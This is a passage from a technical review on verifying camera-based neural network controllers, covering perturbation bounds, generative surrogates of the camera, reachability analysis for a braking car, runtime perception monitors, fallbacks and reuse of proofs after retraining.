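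If the edge of a dark car with brightness 0.1 moves sideways by one pixel against a road with brightness 0.9, each pixel along the edge changes by 0.8, or 204 of the 255 brightness levels, while most other pixels stay the same. To cover this shift, δ has to be 0.8. But δ applies to every pixel, so the bound must allow all of them to change by up to 0.8, in any combination.

With δ = 0.8, any picture with brightness values between 0.1 and 0.9 can turn into any other such picture, so a picture of a car at a gap of 0.5 can become one of a car at 1.9. The car-following network was wrong by at most 0.073 on its data set, so its estimates for two such pictures differ by at least 1.4 − 2 × 0.073 = 1.254. Even the exact ε must be at least that large, and the loop tolerates a total error of only 0.133, so a better algorithm wouldn't help.

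Small camera movements have the same effect. Ji, Li and colleagues (*Abstract Rendering*, 2025) sampled images of a reconstructed airport scene as the camera rolled through 0.027 radians, about 1.5°. At least one pixel changed by 80% of the largest possible colour difference, and the average pixel changed by 12%, about 15 times 2/255. Estornell, Jung and Everett (*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, 2025) conclude that a per-pixel limit would have to be "vacuously loose" to cover a slight change of camera angle.

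### What a per-pixel limit is good for

The decoupled proof can still hold when the image changes by more than a small shift in each pixel. When the lead car moves by one pixel, the camera delivers another clean image. Any mistake the network makes on that image counts as nominal error, and ε only has to cover what noise adds. The same is true of glare and rain if the data used to bound the nominal error include them.

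A per-pixel limit suits sensor noise, which shifts each reading slightly, and attacks that change the image data only faintly to avoid notice. It also needs no model of the scene.

A printed patch on the road is harder to handle because it changes pixels by more than δ allows. Errors recorded on ordinary images are also a poor guide to its effect, since an attacker designs it to mislead the network. The program that computes ε could let pixels inside the patch take any value and keep the others fixed, because the difference encoding allows a different limit for each pixel. But the patch could be anywhere in the image and would appear larger as the car approached, so the program would have to cover many positions and sizes.

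The decoupled method therefore accounts for changes in the scene only through the nominal error, which engineers measure rather than bound by proof. Several groups try to prove bounds on the effect of these changes too, by modeling how the state produces an image. A verifier can then compute which images are possible for a range of states.

### Bounding a picture through the motion of its parts

Describing an image change by the motion that causes it can give tighter output bounds than giving each pixel its own range. Suppose a camera has two pixels, and a bright stripe one pixel wide covers the left pixel, then moves right by a fraction s of a pixel. The left pixel now has brightness 1 − s and the right one s. If s can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the brightness of each pixel. Separate ranges for the two pixels therefore also allow an all-black and an all-white image, which the moving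 stripe can't produce. For a network that adds the two pixels, these ranges give an output between 0 and 2. Writing both pixels in terms of s shows that the output is always (1 − s) + s = 1.

Estornell and colleagues use this idea in a closed loop. They divide the image into parts, such as the two linked arms of Acrobot, a standard simulated control task. Each part has a mask that marks its pixels and a movement that depends on the state. The first arm rotates by its joint angle, while the second rotates by its own angle and moves with the end of the first.

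An existing tool, DeepG, computes an upper and a lower limit for every pixel of every part, each a linear function of these movements. The program then layers the parts over the background to get limits for the whole image, and passes those limits through the controller and the equations of motion. This produces a set that contains every possible next state, which the program can use as the starting point for the next step.

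The tests covered Acrobot, CartPole (a cart that balances a pole) and a single pendulum. In each, a six-layer network computed a command from a colour image without separately estimating the state. At 100 × 100 pixels, bounding the possible images took about 4 seconds per step for the pendulum, 17 for CartPole and 26 for Acrobot. At 25 × 25 pixels, it took between 0.4 and 5 seconds.

The reachable sets stayed useful for several steps. That is short for a safety proof, but according to Estornell and colleagues, earlier methods couldn't handle even one step for CartPole and Acrobot under such movements. On Acrobot, the sets loosened faster when the images were larger. This may be because larger images are harder to bound, or because the researchers had to train a separate controller for each image size.

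The method works only if someone can divide the scene into a few objects with known movements, which is easy for an arm on a plain background but very hard for a street. The researchers consider the method well suited to simulation and expect real vehicles to need further guarantees.

### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

For scenes too complicated to analyse by hand, Ji and colleagues start from a three-dimensional reconstruction. This can be a Gaussian splat, which represents the scene as up to a million soft, coloured blobs, or a neural radiance field, a network that gives the colour and opacity of each point in space. Their program bounds the colour of every pixel over a range of camera positions, and a standard verifier then bounds a vision network's output on the resulting images.

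In one test, a camera circled a reconstructed aeroplane at 40 m. The researchers cut the circle into 62,832 arcs, each about 4 mm long. In sampled images, a classifier recognised the aeroplane from 96% of the arcs. The program took 19 hours to prove this for 74.5% of them.

In a second test, the network estimated a position rather than a label, which is closer to what a controller needs. For the splat of the aeroplane, sampled estimates stayed within 20% of the true value in 52% of the small intervals of camera position, and the program proved that bound for 23% of the intervals. For a radiance field of a truck, the figures were 75% and 70%.

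The bounds are loose partly because the program bounds each pixel's colour separately and ignores the connection between neighbouring pixels. The analysis also stops at the output of the vision network, and Ji and colleagues leave certifying control to future work.

### Replacing the camera with a network

A neural network can also learn from examples how the image depends on the state. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) introduced this approach for an aircraft taxiing along a runway, using a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). In training, a generator produces images for given states while a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the generator to produce more realistic images.

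The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two latent variables, which are extra numbers that account for differences between images taken in the same state. Its output is a greyscale image of only 8 × 16 pixels. Joining the generator to the perception network and the controller gives a single network that existing tools can analyse, with four inputs and a steering command as its output. The analysis showed that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting states, as long as the camera delivers only images that the generator can produce.

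The reachable sets in this work were much larger than necessary. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) identifies two causes. The method divides the states into cells and computes a range of commands for each cell. First, it combines the extreme states with the extreme commands, including pairs that never occur together. Second, it rounds the result up to whole cells before the next step.

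Rounding does the most harm when the vehicle moves little in each period. In the second example by Cai and colleagues, a car brakes for a stationary obstacle up to 60 m away. Each cell covers 0.6 m of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed, and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. A car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 cm per period, but that can take it across a border. The analysis then treats it as possibly anywhere in the next cell, so one period later it could be in the cell after that. After about five seconds, the car can have moved at most 1.5 m, but the analysis can no longer rule out that a car that started 60 m away has hit the obstacle.

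The remedies are composition and unrolling. Composition adds the equations of motion to the network as another stage, so the verifier keeps track of which command belongs to which state. Unrolling chains several copies of the generator, controller and equations into one network, so the verifier analyses several periods together and rounds less often.

For the taxiing aircraft, the reachable set eventually stopped growing or moving, so it covers all later times. It contained 661 cells with the old method and 240 with two-step unrolling. For the braking car, simulations found collisions starting from 3,463 of the grid's 10,000 cells. Analysing one period at a time proved none of the other cells safe. Analysing two at a time proved 384 safe, and three at a time proved 2,669 safe, which left 3,868 undecided. Unrolling further would have taken too long.

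Running the controller at 5 Hz instead of 20 Hz cut the undecided share from 39% to 3.5%, because the car moves further between roundings. It also made the car slightly less safe, so a designer who needs a proof could choose the worse controller.

### What should the extra inputs mean?

The cGAN for the braking car has four latent variables, each between −0.01 and 0.01. Nobody can tell which weather or lighting this range covers, because training determined what each variable represents. A wider range might include more real conditions, but it also loosens the bounds.

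In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the latent variables. Their world model generates exactly one 96 × 96 greyscale image for each state. They train it to match the camera's image, with extra weight on the parts that matter, and to lead the controller to the same command as the camera's image would.

If the verifier's result for a set of starting states is inconclusive, it splits the set and tries again. With four state variables, halving every one creates 16 new sets, so it helps to halve only one. The researchers' rule, action-guided splitting, favours variables that change the controller's later actions. In their version of the braking problem, these included brake strength and base deceleration. They aren't visible in an image, but they affect the distance the camera later records, and about half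 of the splits used them.

| System | Time allowed | Starting states left undecided | Time to settle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 400 s | 1.0% | 68 s |
| Pendulum | 400 s | 4.3% | 289 s |
| CartPole, four variables | 800 s | 8.2% | 556 s |
| Braking car, four variables | 800 s | 55.6% | not reached |

The next best splitting rule left 61% of the braking problem undecided. Geng and colleagues also found that, on average, 67% to 78% of the looseness came from the path through the image to the command, and the rest from the equations of motion. For the largest sets of starting states, the image path accounted for 83% to 96%, so images remain the main difficulty even when a small network generates them.

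A model with one image per state can't represent a change in the light. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) restores this variation using a latent variable with a physical meaning. In its model for the braking car, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, which ranges from 0° to 90°, so a proof covers a stated set of lighting conditions. The verifier lets the sun's height change freely between one image and the next, which is sound but pessimistic because the real sun moves slowly.

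### Braking for an obstacle, forwards and backwards

Akinwande and colleagues went back to the 10,000 cells of the braking problem with a procedure that tries cheap checks first:

1. Simulate 5,000 random starts from the cell. If one leads to a confirmed collision, mark the whole cell unsafe.
2. Compute the reachable sets forward in time, and split the cell or tighten the bounds if the result is inconclusive.
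3. Analyse several periods together, as in unrolling.
4. Work backward from the obstacle to find the states that could still lead to a collision. If the forward set at some intermediate moment contains none of them, the cell is safe.

The last step helps because forward sets become looser with every period. The program needs to follow them only to a moment from which a collision is no longer possible, not until the car stops.

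| Camera surrogate (32 × 32 pixels) | Verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| cGAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The backward analysis proved 3,774 of the safe cells in the greyscale problem and 4,216 in the colour one. Analysing several periods together contributed only three cells in total, and the researchers don't yet know why.

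For the colour problem, Akinwande and colleagues report resolving over 80% of the state space. This includes the unsafe cells, and the share proved safe is 47%. Nearly all the undecided cells are ones the program hasn't analysed yet. The researchers estimate that finishing would bring the total computing time to about 3,600 GPU-hours, or five months on a single GPU.

These results are for a fairly simple perception network. In a separate test on 100 nearby cells and their neighbours, a more accurate network was much harder to verify. The program was allowed 10 GPU-hours per network. It proved 120 cells safe for a convolutional network with 98,000 parameters and an average distance error of 0.38 m, but 10 for the original benchmark's attention-based network, which had 1.73 million parameters and an average error of 0.17 m.

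### How far is the surrogate from the camera?

All of these proofs are about computer-generated images. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the cGAN doesn't guarantee safety in the real world, and Ji and colleagues assume that the reconstructed scene is accurate. The 2021 work on the taxiing aircraft used a recall score to compare generators. This score helps in choosing a generator but doesn't bound how much its images can differ from the camera's.

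Akinwande and colleagues compared generated images with held-out frames from a driving simulator. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square error was 0.118 for their colour world model and 0.186 for the greyscale cGAN. The cGAN reproduced the average brightness of the scene but lost its structure, scoring only 0.449 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical. The only braking problem that anyone has completely settled uses the cGAN, the less accurate of the two models.

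A certified ε can cover the gap between the drawn image and the real one only if every pixel is within δ. The two estimates would then differ by at most ε, and the safety analysis could include that difference as an additional error. But the measured errors are too large. A root-mean-square error of 0.118 means that some pixel in some frame is off by at least 30 brightness levels, or 15 times the δ of 2/255. For the tiny runway images, the best world model's error was 0.032, still four times δ.

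Better reconstructions may narrow this gap. *QuantileGS* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the colour errors of images rendered from Gaussian splats. It applies these bounds to choosing new camera views, compressing scenes and tracking, not to verification. Such a bound could still supply a δ that holds with a stated probability, but δ would have to be small enough for ε to be useful.

In an earlier version of their paper, Geng and colleagues compared whole runs instead. They ran the simulated system twice from each random start state, once with the simulator's images and once with the world model's, and recorded the largest distance between the two paths. They used conformal prediction to turn these distances into a margin that holds for a new random start with 95% probability. The program then enlarged the final reachable set by this margin.

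| System | Margin | Successful starts confirmed without margin | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |
| CartPole | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |

CartPole is affected most because the pole has to end within 12°, or 0.21 radians, of upright, and the margin takes up almost half of that. Unstable systems also magnify small differences between images, so they tend to need larger margins. The current version of the paper, which introduces action-guided splitting, still limits its certificates to the world model and leaves the transfer to future work.

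The baseline cGAN in the earlier version may show what can go wrong without a margin. Read in the same way, its Mountain Car scores mean that the verifier approved every set of starting states, including the one-third that miss the goal with the simulator's own images. Geng and colleagues say the verifier rejected every set, which doesn't fit the scores. If the scores are right, the verifier proved something about the surrogate that was false for the system the surrogate was supposed to represent.

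That system was also simulated. In every closed-loop test in this section, the surrogate replaced images generated by another program, so the tests don't measure how well it would replace images from a physical camera.

### One joint analysis or two separate ones

Joint analysis ties each error to the states in which it occurs, whereas the decoupled method has to assume the worst image in every state. However, joint analysis doesn't keep perception and control separate, so changing the controller has larger consequences. In the car-following example, which uses the decoupled method, a new controller gain would require only a new invariant set. In the braking example, which uses joint analysis, any change to the controller invalidates the reachable sets, and the greyscale analysis took 1,043 GPU-hours. Both examples use similarly small images, with 3,456 numbers per image for car following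 and 3,072 for braking in colour, so neither approach has yet handled images from a realistic camera.

Both approaches also depend on a quantity that can only come from data, the nominal error for the decoupled method and the surrogate gap for joint analysis. The nominal error is easier to use because it is a distance, which the controller analysis can include directly. The surrogate gap is a pixel error, and a value of 0.118 does not translate directly into an effect on the car's motion.

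Engineers could express the surrogate gap as a distance too. For each recorded state, they would run the perception network on the camera's image and the drawn one, then compare the two estimates. They could then include the largest difference in the joint analysis as an additional error, though it would still be measured rather than proved.

The analysis could use the certified ε in the same way to cover pixel noise, a combination that the 2021 work left open. Because ε holds around every image in X, it also holds around the drawn images if they lie in X. If the analysis let the estimate be off by a further ε in every period, the proof would cover both a moving scene and faint noise. This requires a perception network that outputs a separate estimate. For a controller that turns images directly into commands, engineers would have to bound the change in the command instead.

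## What must still be checked while the vehicle drives?

The car-following proof assumes that the nominal error never exceeds the largest error in the data set. The car has no instrument that could check this, though other assumptions are easier to check.

### Which assumptions can fail on the road?

| Assumption | What the vehicle can check | Cost | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image lies in the input domain X | Whether each pixel is within its limits | 6,912 comparisons per image in the car-following example | The clean image |
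| No pixel is off by more than δ | Only indirect signs, such as unusual noise | Low | The clean image, and so the size of the perturbation |
| The nominal error stays within its limit | Whether a second sensor agrees | Another sensor | The true gap |
| Disturbances and model errors stay within their bounds | Whether the observed motion fits the equations | Low | Deviations smaller than the estimation error |
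| The state is in the invariant set | Whether the estimate, widened by η, fits inside | A few multiplications | The exact state |
| The network is the certified one | A checksum of its weights | Negligible | Nothing about the weights |

Monitors for ordinary software can often read the system's state and compare it with a rule. But for perception, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that the correct answer isn't available while the vehicle drives. A perception monitor therefore has to rely on indirect evidence from other sensors, physical laws, earlier images or the network's own neurons.

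The perturbation is the hardest to check. A range check on the pixels doesn't help much, because a pixel can change by far more than δ and stay within its limits. When Wang and colleagues attacked the simulated car with perturbations of 10/255, about 17% of the simulations became unsafe, yet most of the perturbed images would probably have passed a range check. Specialised attack detectors exist, but *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues) notes that researchers dispute the reported accuracy of many of them.

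A disturbance outside its assumed range can take seconds to detect. Estimation error alone can make two distance estimates taken 0.1 seconds apart differ by 0.26, which implies a relative speed of 2.6, while the lead car's assumed speed range is only 0.4 wide. Over five seconds, the same error changes the average speed by only about 0.05. If the lead car drives at 0.1 instead of the assumed minimum of 0.2, it can therefore take about five seconds to prove the violation from the estimates. By then the lead car is 0.5 further back than the proof's assumptions allow.

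Not every assumption matters at every moment. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, consider an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. While its detector reports no obstacle, the accuracy of the obstacle's distance is irrelevant, but a missed obstacle is not. Once it reports one, the distance matters. Ignoring irrelevant assumptions avoids needless alarms. (The paper's formula swaps the conditions for missed and false obstacles, but its explanation has them the right way round.)

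### Range checks on pixels and neurons

In the car-following example, X is a box of pixel ranges, so the program can check quickly and exactly whether the camera's image lies in X. The clean image must lie in X too. If the program narrows each range by δ at both ends, the clean image is in X whenever the camera's image passes the check and the perturbation is within δ.

A box of pixel values also contains many meaningless pictures. A monitor can detect unfamiliar images by checking neurons deeper in the network, which respond to larger features. Engineers run the training images through the network, record the smallest and largest value of each neuron in one layer, and widen each range by a small margin. On the road, the monitor raises an alarm if any neuron's value leaves its range. The network computes these values anyway, so the check adds little computation.

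In the toy network, h₁ = max(0, a + 0.5b), h₂ = max(0, b − 0.5a) and the output is max(0, h₁ − h₂). Suppose the training inputs are (0.2, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Without a margin, the recorded ranges are 0.4 to 0.8 for h₁ and 0.1 to 0.4 for h₂. The input (1, 1) gives h₁ = 1.5, which is outside the recorded range and triggers an alarm.

An offline proof can also assume that the monitored values stay within their recorded ranges, because the range monitor raises an alarm when they don't. The verifier starts from these ranges and analyses only the later layers, which is much easier than starting from the pixels. In the toy network, the output is at most 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for any input that doesn't raise an alarm, though it may still be wrong.

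### Activation patterns and the robust variant

Another type of monitor records whether each monitored neuron is on or off. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) introduced it for classifiers, with a "comfort zone" for each class. The zone contains every pattern that a correctly classified training image produced and any pattern that differs from one of these in only a few neurons. A compact data structure called a binary decision diagram keeps the lookup time proportional to the number of monitored neurons.

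All three training inputs of the toy network turn both hidden neurons on. The input (−0.4, 0.8) leaves h₁ off, so it triggers an alarm. The input (1, 1) turns both on and passes, although the range monitor rejected it.

On a laboratory race track, small changes in the light caused false alarms on ordinary images. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a monitor that allows for such changes. For each training image, a program bounds the values that every monitored neuron can take when the input changes by up to Δ. If the bounds allow a neuron to be either on or off, the monitor accepts both. In the toy network with Δ = 0.1, the sum arriving at h₂ for the input (0.6, 0.4) lies between −0.05 and 0.25, so the monitor also accepts the pattern with h₁ on and h₂ off.

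An image within Δ of any training image is then guaranteed not to trigger an alarm. However, the monitor is not guaranteed to detect a strange image. An alarm also does not prove that the perturbation exceeds δ, because the clean image may be unlike anything in the training data.

On the race track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. At ten images per second, that is one every 80 seconds instead of every 16. The monitor detected unusual scenes, such as darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, about as often as before, but Cheng doesn't give the rate. Some other monitors had no false alarms but hardly ever raised an alarm.

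### How well do monitors detect errors?

Recent tests are discouraging. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that locates runways in images taken during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the planned limits. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with those of the training images. The third is a range monitor on neurons near the output.

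The network was wrong on 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. These rejection rates follow from the published results.

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% |
| Neuron ranges | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same percentage in both columns, so the first two monitors are barely better than chance on this test. Among the images that passed all three monitors, the network was still wrong on 18%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

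The researchers also added noise, blur, fog and extra brightness to the images. At the lowest noise level, the image statistics caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of all images. At the highest noise level, the range monitor, which was an ordinary one rather than the provably robust kind, rejected 6% of the wrong results and 46% of the correct ones. It checks only the runways the network reports, so it may have nothing to check if the network misses a runway.

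*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) found similar results on dashboard-camera images. It compared four monitors that used the weather, the type of road, the time of day and the image quality to predict whether an object detector would miss something. None of them caught more errors than a monitor that raised alarms at random. Roughly 40% of all images contained an error, but the two monitors with few false alarms caught errors on only 2–3% of all images.

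Frequent false alarms slow or stop the vehicle needlessly. They can also teach human operators to ignore the warnings, as *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

If an assumption can't be checked directly, a monitor can still estimate the probability that it holds. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) first verify the system offline and list the assumptions that the proof needs. They then build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it on recorded runs, so that an assumption with a reported confidence of 80% holds about 80% of the time. Finally, they combine the confidences, most simply by multiplying them, which gives about 95% for five assumptions at 99% each.

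The proof guarantees safety whenever all its assumptions hold, so the probability of safety is at least the probability that they hold. If the combined monitor overstates the probability that the assumptions hold by at most five percentage points, the same estimate overstates the probability of safety by at most five points.

Multiplying the probabilities that each assumption holds treats the assumptions as independent. Suppose two assumptions each fail 10% of the time, so the product is 81%. If they always fail together, for example in fog, they both hold 90% of the time, and the product is too low. If they never fail together, they both hold 80% of the time, and the product is slightly too high.

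The tests used Mountain Car and a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipe. In each system, one monitor estimated whether the vehicle was in a verified state, and another checked whether the last few observations fitted the equations of motion. This table shows the probability that a monitor's confidence is higher at a random safe moment than at a random unsafe one. Guessing would give 0.5.

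| System | State monitor | Motion monitor | Product of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The product was better than either monitor alone, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle. At some confidence levels, it overstated the probability of safety by about 18 percentage points. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors "as an early warning rather than a final arbiter of safety".

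### One control period

In the car-following example, the gap has to stay between 0.5 and 1.9, and η is 0.1298. When the car is driving at 0.4, the largest invariant set contains gaps from about 0.72 to 1.68, calculated from the published equations. Engineers would compute the set for all speeds beforehand and store it in the car.

1. The program checks the ranges of the pixels and neurons. If any value is outside its range, the program ignores the new estimate and hands over to the fallback.
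2. Suppose the image passes and the network estimates a gap of 1.50. The program widens this by η, so the true gap lies between 1.37 and 1.63.
3. Both ends lie in the invariant set. The set is convex, so every gap between them does too, and the controller uses the estimate as usual.
4. If the estimate had been 0.80, the gap could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.93. The lower end lies outside the set, so the fallback takes over.

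This test is stricter than the proof requires. A true gap of 0.80 lies in the invariant set, but even a perfect estimate of it fails the test. A more lenient program would raise an alarm only when the whole widened range lies outside the set. If the car started inside the set, this can't happen while the assumptions hold. Every alarm would therefore mean that an assumption had failed, but it might come too late.

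The check can detect more errors if it also uses the previous estimate. Suppose that estimate was 1.20, which put the gap between 1.07 and 1.33 and led the controller to command no acceleration. The gap can change by at most 0.0205 in one period, so it must now lie between 1.05 and 1.35. A new estimate of 1.60 would put it above 1.47. The two ranges don't overlap, so at least one assumption has failed, although the comparison doesn't show which. An attacker can avoid detection by raising the estimate by only 0.02 per period, because a lead car driving at 0.6 would have the same effect.

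### What the fallback needs

Suppose the fallback slows the car from 0.4 to 0.2, the lead car's lowest assumed speed, and reduces the speed by 0.2 every second. If the lead car drives at 0.2 throughout, the gap shrinks by 0.1. The smallest possible starting gap, 0.67, would fall to 0.57, which is safe. But if the car starts at 0.7, the same braking shrinks the gap by 0.625. A gap of 1.0 would fall to 0.375, even though the speed and the gap were within their limits when the fallback took over. The program must therefore hand over to the fallback while the car is in a state from which the fallback is proved safe, allowing for any delay before it acts.

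This fallback needs only the car's speed, which doesn't come from the camera. If it used the network's estimate to decide how hard to brake, the image that caused the controller's error could cause an error in the fallback too. For example, if the network estimated a true gap of 0.7 as 1.5, the car would brake gently when it needed to brake hard.

Braking without knowing the gap can only be a temporary solution. If the lead car accelerates to 0.6 while the following car stays at 0.2, the gap grows from 0.57 to more than 1.9 in just over three seconds. Designers can decide that losing the lead car is safe, or give the fallback its own distance sensor, like the laser scanner on the robot that used POLAR-Express.

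Miao and colleagues correct the estimate instead of switching to a fallback. Their program uses a neural network trained on recorded data to predict a set of states that could have produced the current estimate. The program discards states outside the invariant set, and the controller then acts as if the most dangerous remaining state were the true one. In simulated cruise control, this kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios that had previously ended in a collision or lane departure. On average, those 33 runs took only 2.8% longer than they did with perfect perception.

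In the other 12 scenarios, the predicted set sometimes missed the true state. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so at ten images per second it would miss almost once a second. The method's safety theorem holds only if the set always contains the true state.

### Reusing a proof after an update

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how alarms can lead engineers to retrain the network and revise its safety case. Verifying the retrained network from scratch may take hours, but much of the old proof may still apply. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) reuses the ranges that the first proof established for each layer.

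If only the input domain grows, the verifier has to show that the new inputs still produce values within an early layer's old range. The old proof then applies from that layer on. In one small example, the old proof bounds a second-layer neuron between 0 and 12 for inputs from −1 to 1. Raising the upper input limit to 1.1 increases the quick interval bound to 12.4, which exceeds the old limit. An exact calculation for these two layers gives a maximum of 6.2, so the rest of the proof still holds.

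If the weights change, the verifier checks whether each new layer still maps its old input range into its old output range. These checks can run in parallel. If a check fails, the verifier computes a larger output range for that layer and propagates it through the later layers until the result fits inside an old range again. In the worst case, it has to redo the whole proof.

The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car whose network chooses the next point to steer towards from a 224 × 224 pixel image. They drove the car around a track and used a range monitor to find values outside the original domain. For four networks, extending the proof to the larger domain took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original verification time. After retraining, it took 4.19% to 37.52%, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. The proofs covered only the layers after the convolutions, and retraining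 left the convolutional layers unchanged, so the savings for a whole camera network are unknown.

Other methods reuse results from the verifier's earlier search. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the case distinctions that worked for the old network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses combinations of cases that the verifier has already ruled out when it checks related questions about the same network. Reusing them made verification 1.35 times as fast when searching for the largest tolerable perturbation and 1.92 times as fast when splitting the input domain.

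The layer-by-layer method should also work for ε, because the twin-network algorithm stores ranges for the differences between the two copies. If engineers bound ε with GROCET or a product of layer norms, they don't need to recalculate it for a larger input domain X, because those bounds don't depend on X. New weights require a new check of ε. Engineers also have to measure the nominal error again on fresh images and record new ranges for the monitors, and the old proof doesn't shorten either task.
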